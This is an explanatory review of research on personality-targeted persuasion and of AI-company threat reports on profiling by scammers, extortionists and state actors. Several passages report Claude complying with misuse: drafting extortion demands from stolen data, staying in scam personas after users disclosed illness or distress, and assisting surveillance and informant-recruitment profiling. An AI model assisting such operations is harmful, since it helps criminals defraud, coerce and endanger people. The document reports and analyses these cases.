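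## Experiments on messages tailored to a person's traits

A company that uses psychological targeting might send extraverts an advertisement about dancing all night and introverts one about a quiet evening at home. Tailoring the message is worthwhile only if it works better than sending everyone the best single message.

### What to compare a tailored message with

Many experiments use an easier test, in which matched messages only have to beat mismatched ones. The dancing ad may put introverts off, so the quiet ad can win without being any better than an ordinary ad. An advertiser who didn't match messages would send everyone one good message rather than deliberately send people the wrong version, so an experiment that leaves out that message can't show that matching is worth doing.

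Experiments also differ in what they match messages to. Some researchers measure people's traits with a questionnaire, which gives better information than a leaked database normally would. Others infer traits from records such as Facebook Likes, which adds prediction errors. Still others use demographics such as age, gender and political party, which campaigns can obtain easily. Demographics aren't personality traits, so even if matching on them doesn't help, matching on personality might.

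### The Facebook experiments

The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, and counted clicks and purchases or app installs rather than asking people's opinions of the ads.

Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to find Likes whose users had unusually high or low average scores on a trait. For example, they put people who liked "Stargate" in the introverted audience and people who liked "Making People Laugh" in the extraverted one. This meant they inferred each person's trait from a single Like.

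A British beauty retailer's campaign, aimed only at women, used some ads designed for introverts and others for extraverts. A crossword app's campaign used some ads designed for people low in openness and others for people high in openness. In both campaigns, each audience saw both kinds of ad. A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and were introverted on average. It compared the company's usual ad, which promised intense action, with a new one about winding down after a hard day.

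The table gives rates calculated from the published counts.

| Campaign | Audience | Ad | Clicks per 1,000 people | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty retailer | Introverted | For introverts (matched) | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| Beauty retailer | Introverted | For extraverts | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer | Extraverted | For extraverts (matched) | 3.2 | 14.4 |
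| Beauty retailer | Extraverted | For introverts | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app | High openness | For high openness (matched) | 14.6 | 478 |
| Crossword app | High openness | For low openness | 10.6 | 537 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | For low openness (matched) | 16.3 | 956 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | For high openness | 12.5 | 415 |
| Puzzle game | Introverted | Winding down (matched) | 7.3 | 374 |
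| Puzzle game | Introverted | Usual ad | 5.6 | 324 |

Matz and colleagues report that women who saw a beauty ad matched to their traits were 54 percent more likely to buy something than women who saw a mismatched one, although they were no more likely to click. For the crossword app, matching raised clicks by 38 percent and installs by 31 percent. The new puzzle ad got 30 percent more clicks and 15 percent more installs than the usual one.

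The 54 percent increase sounds large because purchases were rare. More than 3 million women made 390 purchases, and matching added about one purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

The gain also shrinks when matching is compared with showing everyone the more effective ads. If the two audiences were the same size, 15.1 women per 100,000 would buy with matched ads, compared with 13.6 if everyone saw the ads for introverts. This reduces the advantage of matching from 54 percent to 11 percent. The remaining advantage comes entirely from the extraverted audience, where matched ads led to 117 purchases and the ads for introverts led to 90, a difference that could be due to chance.

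For the crossword app, the ad designed for people low in openness got more installs than the other ad in both audiences. Showing it to everyone would have produced about 746 installs per 100,000 people, compared with 717 for showing each audience the ad that matched its personality. Matching did produce more clicks than either ad would have alone, about 15.4 per 1,000 people compared with 13.6, but the company presumably wanted installs.

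These comparisons slightly favour the single ad, because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the results. But an advertiser can do nearly the same thing by testing several ads on a small group before buying the rest of the campaign.

The puzzle campaign included a realistic alternative, the company's usual ad. But the main comparison didn't show the new ad to extraverts, so people in general may have preferred the new ad. Matz and colleagues say their additional analyses make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

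### Who saw which ad

In an ordinary experiment, chance decides who gets which message. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that the Facebook campaigns did not assign messages randomly enough to show what caused the differences. The advertiser chooses an audience and supplies the ads, but Facebook's delivery system decides which people in that audience see them.

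Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* how Meta chooses which ads to show. Each time someone could see an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. The result depends on how much each advertiser will pay and on Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click, buy or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Because these predictions depend on the ad, two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different people.

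If the system shows the quiet beauty ad mostly to introverted women who often shop online, and the lively one mostly to introverted women who click but rarely buy, the quiet ad will sell more even if the two are equally persuasive. In the real campaign, about 4.6 percent of the people who clicked a matched ad bought something, compared with 3.0 percent of those who clicked a mismatched one. Either the ads or a difference in who saw them could have caused that gap.

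In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agreed that delivery systems can threaten field studies of this kind, but considered it very unlikely that this explained their results. Matching helped in both audiences for the beauty retailer, which supports their view. Delivery alone could have produced this only if the system had shown likely buyers one kind of ad among introverts and the other kind among extraverts. The purchase result also held after the researchers adjusted for age.

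This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A system that learns who responds to which ad could create such a crossed pattern. It could also hide a real effect by finding the most outgoing people in the introverted audience and showing them the ads for extraverts, so that the mismatched ads did better than they otherwise would.

Later evidence supports the general worry. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared campaigns on Meta's platforms, and measured how much the audiences for each version differed. In 22 percent of comparisons, the audiences differed in some characteristic by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The figure was only 0.16 percent in 3,204 tests that instead compared people eligible to see a campaign with a randomly chosen group who were not.

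Burtch and colleagues also found that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same budget, audience, placements and other settings. In the 20 tests that did this fully, they found no sign of imbalance. Most of these researchers work for Meta, which sells the ads, but one, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 objection. In *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), however, academics say that this kind of targeting makes it impossible to separate an ad's effect from the platform's choice of viewers.

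None of this shows how unbalanced the 2017 campaigns were. They still provide rare evidence about real purchases, but they don't establish that personality matching caused the extra sales. The better single ad did nearly as well as matching for one product and slightly better for another.

### Messages written by language models

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide what each person sees. Language models have made these experiments much cheaper, since a model can write a separate message for each trait or even each participant.

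Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments on tailored messages, with 1,788 participants in total, for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT for short messages with simple requests, such as an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They measured participants' traits with a 30-statement Big Five questionnaire rather than inferring them.

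In the first experiments, people saw two iPhone ads written for opposite ends of a trait and said which they found more effective. Among 471 people, more extraverted participants tended to prefer the ad for extraverts (standardized effect 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship). The effects were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, with none for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no clear difference.

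These experiments show that people can recognise and prefer an ad that suits them. They are weaker evidence of persuasion, because participants had to pick one of two ads even if neither made them want the phone. A later experiment showed each of 320 people only one iPhone ad. Participants again rated a matching ad as more effective (0.25), but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay. Extraverts were willing to pay more for the phone whichever ad they saw.

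The most relevant experiment compared tailored ads with ordinary ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. For each person, ChatGPT wrote an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to the trait on which that person was furthest from average. Participants rated these ads and ordinary ads for the same products.

On average, they rated the tailored Rome ad 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $58 more for the trip. Both effects were small, at 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.16 means that about 56 percent would prefer the tailored ad. For the sneakers, neither measure differed significantly.

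Even the Rome result may not come entirely from matching. Nobody rated an ad written for someone else's personality, so the tailored ads could have been better for everyone. The published examples are longer and more vivid than the ordinary one. An ad for a careless person, for instance, tells readers to sleep in and forget about schedules, which many conscientious people might also enjoy on holiday. The ordinary ad was also picked at random from five rather than chosen for quality.

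Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects across all the experiments. Thirty were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, which is much better than chance and good evidence that some matching effects are real. But the experiments measured only opinions and stated intentions, and the effects tended to be weaker when people had to name a price.

### Political ads matched to openness

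In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took ten political ads that had appeared on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated how persuasive the ads were, from 1 to 5, and responded to 12 questionnaire statements about openness.

For each person and ad, the researchers calculated

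mismatch = |person's openness − ad's openness|,

with both in standard deviations. A person one standard deviation above average who sees an ad one standard deviation below average has a mismatch of 2. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 in a study of 440 people and by 0.08 in a study of about 800. A mismatch of 2 therefore costs an ad about 0.16 points.

The researchers then had language models rewrite the ads for people with high or low openness. The effect of matching was 0.03 for versions written by ChatGPT and 0.01, not quite statistically significant, for versions by the older GPT-3. The generated ads benefited less from matching than the real ones. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reports that matched ads kept their advantage when people were warned about the targeting.

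Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in close elections. They estimate that if 100,000 people saw perfectly matched ads instead of ads with a typical mismatch, 2,490 more would be persuaded. They count someone as persuaded if that person rates the ad above the middle of the scale, so a person whose rating rises from 2.9 to 3.1 counts even if their opinion and vote stay the same. The researchers defend the measure by citing a review in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at .41 with attitudes or intentions. That is a real link, but it is too weak to treat each additional person persuaded as a vote gained.

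They also describe personalised ads as more effective than non-personalised ones, but their experiments compared better-matched ads with worse-matched ones and had no separate group that saw the best general ad.

### A test against a general message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with untailored ones in an experiment with 8,587 people on four political issues. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words while participants waited, using the age, gender, party and other characteristics each had reported. Other participants read a message that GPT-4 had written without any information about its reader, or one tailored to the wrong characteristics. A control group provided the baseline.

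The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with the control group. The overall average gives more weight to the more precise results.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Not tailored | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
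| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, the general message did 1.4 points better than the tailored one, a difference that could be due to chance. On China and NATO, it did significantly better. Judging from the reported statistics, the true effect of tailoring is probably between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8 points relative to the general message, so a large advantage is unlikely.

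The NATO result shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Correctly tailored messages moved opinion almost six times as far as wrongly tailored ones, but an untailored message was one and a half times as persuasive as the correctly tailored ones. If Hackenburg and Margetts had tested only the tailored messages, they could have reported a striking success for tailoring.

In the experiment, reading the general message moved opinion by 6.2 points on average. Tailoring a message to the reader's correct characteristics instead of incorrect ones added 1.7 points, and each additional characteristic that GPT-4 used added 0.13, but neither effect was significantly different from zero. The issue a message addressed made a much bigger difference, perhaps because nearly everyone already supported renewable energy and could not become much more supportive.

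Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why tailoring failed. The same arguments may be the most persuasive for most people. GPT-4's messages may also misrepresent what a group believes, or assume that all its members hold the group's most common view. A 60-year-old Republican woman may find a message full of stereotypes about older Republican women less convincing than a plain argument.

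### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Study | Matched on | Compared with | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matz and colleagues (2017) | Traits inferred from one Like | Mismatched ads, or the usual ad in one campaign | Clicks, purchases and installs |
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Mostly measured traits | Mismatched ads, or ordinary ads in one experiment | Ratings and stated willingness to pay |
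| Simchon and colleagues (2024) | Measured openness | Ads with a worse match | Ratings of persuasiveness |
| Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) | Demographics and politics | A general message, wrongly tailored messages and a control group | Opinions about an issue |

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the 2024 study of generated ads, objected in a letter that the political experiment was unlikely to find an effect. They argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalised the messages enough, and that age or gender provides much less information for tailoring a message than a psychological profile does.

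In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts accept that GPT-4 personalised the messages only slightly. Participants who got a tailored message were about 4 percentage points more likely to think it would appeal to someone somewhat like them. But they call the complaint about demographics puzzling, because decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political views, and campaigns can actually get this information. They also say that their experiment measured changes in opinion directly, unlike some of the studies that found an advantage for personalisation. They expect that personalisation may succeed with other models or methods.

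An experiment on demographics can't rule out an effect of personality, but the studies that found one mostly used the easier comparison and the softer outcome. Only one experiment measured people's traits and compared tailored ads with ordinary ones. It found a small advantage for one product and no clear advantage for the other.

Older research supports a small average effect. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests that found an average correlation of .17 for matching messages to people's motives. Matz and colleagues note that some critics attribute part of such effects to study design. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues in which matching on demographic and political characteristics beat other strategies, but only on some issues. So demographics may help in some campaigns, even though they didn't help GPT-4 in this one.

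### Advertising and debates since 2024

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested neuroticism, a trait that matters more for manipulation. They asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone ads aimed at people high in neuroticism or openness, and compared these with ads that people had written. Four hundred participants each rated one ad and then took a short Big Five questionnaire.

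People high in openness liked the generated ad for openness more than other participants did. Their intention to buy averaged 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for the others. People high in neuroticism rated the ad aimed at them lower than everyone else did, at 3.77 compared with 4.15, though this difference could be due to chance. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an ad plays on their worries.

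The openness result is weaker evidence for matching than it seems, because it compares different people's reactions to the same ad. People high in openness may like new phones more whatever the ad says, just as extraverts in the 2024 study were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever ad they saw. When participants chose their favourite of all four ads, the two written for openness together received 58 percent of the choices, so they may have been better ads for most people.

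This part of the research first appeared in 2024. For the newer part, 800 people chose between a human-made phone ad and one made with recent AI models. Both ads used the same general appeal, and neither was tailored to the viewer. Participants preferred the AI ad 59 percent of the time. The share was 63 percent when the ads cited experts and 62.5 percent when they stressed the phone's popularity, but only 51.5 percent when they warned that supplies were limited.

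The two parts of the paper show that AI can produce an ad that many people like without knowing anything about them. The parts used different models, measures and participants, so they don't show that a general appeal beats a tailored one, despite the phrase "From Personalization Parity to Persuasion Superiority" in the paper's title.

A conversation gives a model more chances to adapt than a single ad does. Meguellati and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 debated with people after receiving demographic information about them. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of debates. That figure combines the effect of personalisation with other differences between how GPT-4 and people argue. The effect of personalisation alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it, which could be much smaller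 than the gap between GPT-4 and a human.

Meguellati and colleagues cite other research that gives a reason to expect this. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, but giving it a persona that matched the reader added little on average. Another study found that AI messages changed people's attitudes, but tailored messages were only modestly more effective than a well-written general one.

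Targeting can matter a great deal even when it doesn't involve personality. In a field experiment reported in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension that hid nearly all ads for some of them and replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones for others. Without targeting, people clicked on far fewer ads. Ordinary targeting mainly decides which product someone sees, such as running shoes for a person who has been looking for them, and this requires a record of what the person wants rather than an estimate of how extraverted they are.

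### What happens when the trait is a guess

Most of the survey experiments used questionnaire scores. Someone working from phone logs or leaked messages would have only a prediction, perhaps one that correlates with those scores at r = 0.3. Even when the researchers knew people's measured traits, the Rome ad had only a small advantage over an ordinary ad, of 0.16 standard deviations.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

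- The whole advantage came from matching, and none of it from better writing.
- The benefit of an ad grows in proportion to how far someone is from average in the direction that the ad suits. An ad for the wrong end of the trait does equal harm.
- Predicted and measured scores follow bell curves, and the correlation is still 0.3 among the people who receive the ads.
- People respond to the ads as they did in the survey, and their preferences vary as widely.

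Someone whose prediction is one standard deviation above average will typically score only 0.3 standard deviations above average, so the benefit shrinks in the same proportion:

advantage with a predicted trait = r × advantage with a measured trait = 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048.

If a million people saw both ads, about 564,000 would prefer the one tailored to their measured traits and 436,000 the ordinary one, a lead of 128,000. With predicted traits, the split would be about 519,000 to 481,000, a lead of 38,000. The extra amount people said they would pay would fall from $58 to about $17.

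A lead of 38,000 people is still large, but it counts preferences between two ads, not purchases. In the beauty campaign, fewer than 2 in 10,000 women bought anything, whichever ad they saw. The sender must also pay for the data and for several versions of the message, and could lose the whole advantage by neglecting the general version.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about how matching works. In Simchon and colleagues' model, an ad appeals less the further it is from the reader's own level of openness, in either direction. For a prediction with r = 0.3, the earlier formula gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.95, so an ad written for someone's predicted score is, on average, only about 5 percent closer to them than one written for the average person. Under this model, a sender would keep about 5 percent of the benefit of tailoring ads to measured traits, not 30 percent.

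Messaging only the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion would benefit the sender about twice as much per message as messaging everyone predicted to be above average, but the other 90% would not receive a message.

The results of the 2017 Facebook campaigns already include the errors of guessing a trait from one Like, so it would be wrong to apply the same discount to them. Matz and colleagues argue, plausibly, that using a person's full history of Likes would have worked better. But they chose Likes from the two extremes of each trait, so the effect across all Facebook users could be smaller.

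### Fraud and coercion

These experiments tested messages about phones, trips, games and politics. Hardly any research of this kind tests whether matching a message to someone's personality makes them more likely to send money to a stranger, reveal a password or give in to a threat. This is partly for ethical reasons. Matz and colleagues began with consumer products in 2017 because these were relatively uncontroversial. They warned that someone could aim casino ads at people whose traits are linked to problem gambling, but they didn't test this.

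Advertising experiments may overstate or understate how well tailored messages would work in fraud. Most people who see an ad lose nothing by liking it, but a fraud victim has reasons to be suspicious, so a slight preference for a message's style may not change what they do. However, a fraudster can talk to a victim for weeks, notice what works and change approach. An experiment with a single ad can't measure the effect of adapting in this way. A debate with GPT-4 comes closer, but still has no money at stake.

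Coercion depends even less on the style of the message. A blackmailer who has someone's private photographs already has power over that person, and gains little from knowing whether they are an introvert or an extravert. Personality might affect who pays or who goes to the police, but none of these experiments measured that.

Researchers could safely test part of the fraud question by adding personality measures to the phishing drills that some employers already run. They could randomly assign staff who had consented in advance to this kind of research to receive a message matched to their personality, a mismatched one or the best general one, and count who enters a password on a harmless page. The general message would have to be convincing, such as a notice about an unpaid invoice, because profiling a victim's personality helps a fraudster only if it works better than a good general message.

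## Documented use by criminals, states and political groups

Evidence of what criminals and governments do with personal data comes mostly from case reports, in which a company or a group of researchers describes an operation it has uncovered. Experiments on tailored messages do not provide this evidence, because they measure how volunteers respond. The case reports describe a lot of profiling, most of it concerned with people's money, families, politics and work rather than their personality traits.

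### What a case report can show

A case report can establish that someone tried profiling, but not how common the practice is, because nobody knows how many similar operations went unnoticed. It also rarely shows whether profiling made a difference, because that would require comparing the victims with similar people whom the same criminals approached without a profile.

Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which can see what its customers ask Claude to do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so counting them would reveal little about ordinary crime. Anthropic also can't see an influence operation once it goes live, so it may know the plan in detail but very little about what happened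 to the targets. Criminals who run a model on their own computers may not appear in its reports.

Anthropic has an interest in making its investigators look effective, but in the report it also admits failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation in which Claude complied with requests across many sessions.

Figures for total scam losses don't show how many scammers profiled their victims. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The difference suggests that most victims never report the crime, that the estimates are very uncertain, or both.

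### Stolen data and extortion

Even when a case is documented, little may be known about its outcome. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a forum member who turned victims' browsing records from stealer logs into ranked interests. Anthropic says such profiles help criminals choose victims and plan later attacks. But the forum member was demonstrating the method to other hackers, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attack that used a profile.

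It also doesn't report whether anyone checked the profiles. A count of website visits needs little checking, but if a family shares a computer, one victim's profile may combine one person's interest in mortgages with another's interest in cartoons.

In another case from the same report, a criminal used Claude to steal data in an extortion operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and Social Security numbers. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid, usually between $75,000 and $500,000.

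Anthropic calls these demands "psychologically targeted", but they appear to have been tailored to each organisation rather than to the personalities of the executives who would read them. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. The ransom notes included the organisation's financial figures and number of employees, and threats based on the regulations in its industry. Anthropic published a simulated note, based on the real ones, that threatens a company with cancelled defence contracts, lawsuits and penalties, which would worry executives whatever their personality.

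Claude also drew up other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it or extorting the people it describes. One option in a simulated plan is to threaten an organisation's major donors with disclosure of their donations. This requires knowing who gave money and might want to keep it private, which a donor database already shows.

Anthropic banned the accounts and gave technical information about the attack to the authorities. Anthropic doesn't say whether any organisation paid. If any did, the theft of their patients' records would be a more obvious reason than the wording of the note.

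### Romance and investment scams

The third case from 2025 was a Telegram service for people running romance scams, with more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning high in emotional intelligence. One user asked for a compliment to send to a potential victim.

The service generated replies and images from whatever the customer supplied. Anthropic doesn't describe it as measuring the victim's emotional intelligence or personality. Its main benefit was probably that scammers could write convincing messages in languages they didn't speak well. The service supported scams aimed at people in the United States, Japan and Korea, but the report doesn't give the number of victims or the amount they lost.

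The scams section of the 2026 report describes a larger operation, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, although the studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make the apps look authentic. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. Users had to pay to keep talking once they used up their quota.

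These conversations could have revealed a lot about users' personalities. Peters and colleagues found that a chatbot could predict traits fairly well from 15 messages if it asked the right questions. But Anthropic reports no sign that the studio tried this. The personas took every user through the same stages of conversation. The system did track which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, which is far more useful for fraud than a personality score.

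In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. In its reasoning, Claude sometimes recognised the harm, but it continued to play its role. The report doesn't say how much the users spent, or whether the studio recorded these disclosures or used them to get more money.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes similar methods used by a network in Cambodia that combined fake romances, investments, gambling offers and demands from people posing as police. The scammers relied on promises of guaranteed returns, romantic language, secrecy and urgency. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to assess victims' traits. The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

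Another operation from Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Its operators chose targets by age, sex and country, as an advertiser might.

The 2026 scam network used debt most clearly against its own workers. It recorded what they owed, along with fines and deductions from their pay. Some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI says this fits public reporting on criminal groups that trap workers through debt, but it couldn't establish what happened to any particular person.

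*Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that bots persuaded people to install a suspicious app 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for humans. The comparison doesn't show whether knowing the victim's personality would help either kind of scammer.

Scammers can exploit a victim's weakness without any profiling. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high. Most victims get no help*, describe Simon, who looked for companionship online after his wife of 43 years died. He met "Emily", who stole $800,000 from him over the next few months. Grief and loneliness made him vulnerable, but the scammer didn't need a database to find this out, because Simon was already looking for company and would presumably have explained why.

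Simon says he tried to report the crime to the local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it. Another scammer then contacted him and offered to help recover the money for a fee. That offer relied on the fact that he had been defrauded, which is very weak evidence about his personality.

### Dossiers for approaching particular people

The case that sounds most like personality profiling involved people in Iran, and Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political wing. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. They then analysed 51,944 archived messages and compiled "psychographic dossiers" on dozens of people.

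"Psychographic" is a marketing term for descriptions of people based on their attitudes, values and interests. Anthropic doesn't say what the dossiers contained, so they might have included personality traits. The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people in Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history, probably to tailor political messages to each group.

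If "dozens" means about 50 people, the archive had roughly 1,000 messages per person, some of which the impersonator would have written. That is a lot of text, but nobody is known to have checked the dossiers against questionnaire scores or any other ground truth. People may also write differently to a trusted activist than to their families, especially about politics in a country where people can be arrested for their opinions.

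The conversations did take place, and the operators sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts. Anthropic reports no evidence that anyone changed their views or joined the group. The dossiers could still endanger the people in them, because if the Iranian government obtained them, it would have a list of people who had discussed politics with someone they believed to be an activist.

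A second operation described in the report targeted Uyghurs living in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim ethnic group from China's Xinjiang region. Anthropic believes the operator was aligned with the Chinese government and suggests, with low confidence, that it was a contractor for state security. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It used Claude to help turn them into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment with their cause.

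The operator wanted to recruit people with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and pay them for information. Claude rated how approachable candidates seemed and gave advice while conversations were under way. It refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic banned the accounts, and its report doesn't mention anyone who agreed to become an informant.

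The profiles also recorded who had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. The information would be much less useful to anyone else.

Disillusionment is the most psychological of the three weaknesses, but it is an attitude towards a particular cause at a particular time, and someone high or low in any of the Big Five traits could have it. It is also harder to identify than a family separation, because a fighter who complains about his commander in a group chat may be ready to leave or may only be temporarily frustrated.

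Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes government-backed hackers using Google's Gemini model to research targets. According to The Record's *Nation-state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns*, an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. A biography could hint at someone's personality, but it more directly reveals their profession, employer and interests, which are enough to invent a plausible reason to contact them.

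A North Korean group used Gemini to profile people it considered valuable targets. Security Affairs' *Google* quotes Google as saying that this included gathering information about technical jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. The group needed this information because it often posed as corporate recruiters, and a fake job offer has to match the person's skills and promise a believable salary.

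### Sorting whole populations

Some operations classified large numbers of people without planning to talk to each of them. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform for, or as part of, a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. Claude read social media posts from Iran and the Persian Gulf region in batches of about 25. It estimated each writer's location and political leaning, and assigned the writer to one of six groups: urban, rural, clerical, military, youth or diaspora. The platform then produced briefings in Arabic, probably for government customers in the Gulf.

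The six groups overlap. A 20-year-old soldier from Tehran belongs in three of them, so the label depends partly on which fact the model detects. Claude also rated its confidence in each answer, but the report doesn't mention checking a sample against the writers' real locations and opinions. Without such a check, there is no way to know whether answers given with 90 percent confidence were right 90 percent of the time.

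Journalists had described the company's sales brochure in 2023. Anthropic stopped the work at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the company had gone on to use the brochure's more intrusive methods against real people.

The same report includes several other operations that built profiles or searchable records.

| Operation | Data | What the operators recorded or inferred | Purpose | Known outcome |
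| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese intelligence on religious groups | Sources in several languages, including social media | Birth details, activities related to China, scandals and possible leverage | Reports for state security offices | No reported use of the leverage |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Social media accounts and posts, including 155,216 tweets | Identities and political opposition, including 39 accounts to monitor | Shared case files, which also listed beliefs and criminal records | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
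| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Calls, texts and call records from networks with about 25 million SIM cards | Speakers' identities and possible secret meetings | Dossiers on the user of any chosen phone number | The platform stayed in use after Anthropic's ban |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Census data and millions of voter records | Divisions over race, religion and royalty in each constituency | Political messages through about 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of spread among real communities |
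| Hacker targeting a European political movement | Newly stolen records combined with tens of millions of rows from other breaches | Who had ties to the movement | A public service for looking people up by name | The hacker put the service online; harm to those listed is unknown |

The Malian platform collected call records, the type of data the phone studies used to predict extraversion. An intelligence service would rather know whom someone called and where they met than how extraverted that person is. It can often find whom they called directly in the records, without a personality model.

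The hacker's service, which Anthropic says one person built alone, shows that combining breaches is a real danger. Earlier in the same campaign, the hacker had stolen about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, so the hacker didn't have to infer them from shopping habits or writing style.

The Malaysian operation is the most similar to Cambridge Analytica, which promised to group voters by personality type (Kroll, 2018). The Malaysian platform instead divided the country by constituency and identified existing disputes. Someone who wants to inflame an argument about religion can use a census to learn where this is likely to work, without estimating how neurotic each voter is.

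### The GoLaxy documents

The largest claims about psychological profiling come from documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages studied by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University. The documents outline a system that collects millions of pieces of social media data, builds psychological profiles and creates AI personas to influence people. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) says the company had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

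A profile of a member of Congress could be a list of votes, donors and public statements, with no psychological content. The published descriptions don't specify whether the profiles contained Big Five scores or how anyone checked them.

There is also some doubt about what GoLaxy did with its system. According to *The Record*, the documents indicate that the personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and possibly in the United States. GoLaxy denied the allegations when *The New York Times* contacted it, though the researchers saw pages disappear from its website at about the same time. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide something, but they don't show that the system worked. Internal documents may describe plans as if they were finished products, and companies in this business exaggerate, as Cambridge Analytica did in its marketing.

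Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) warns that people can use AI to shape public opinion quickly and on a massive scale. The documents are good evidence that a company wanted to do this. To learn whether it succeeded, researchers would need to identify the personas, find the people they talked to, and measure whether those people's opinions changed more than other people's.

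Anthropic's cases are a reason for caution about such effects. Most of the content it found in influence operations attracted little or no genuine engagement. State media, which already had radio stations and television channels, reached the most people. But Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their poor results don't show how well they would have done if they had continued.

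### Personality traits and practical weaknesses

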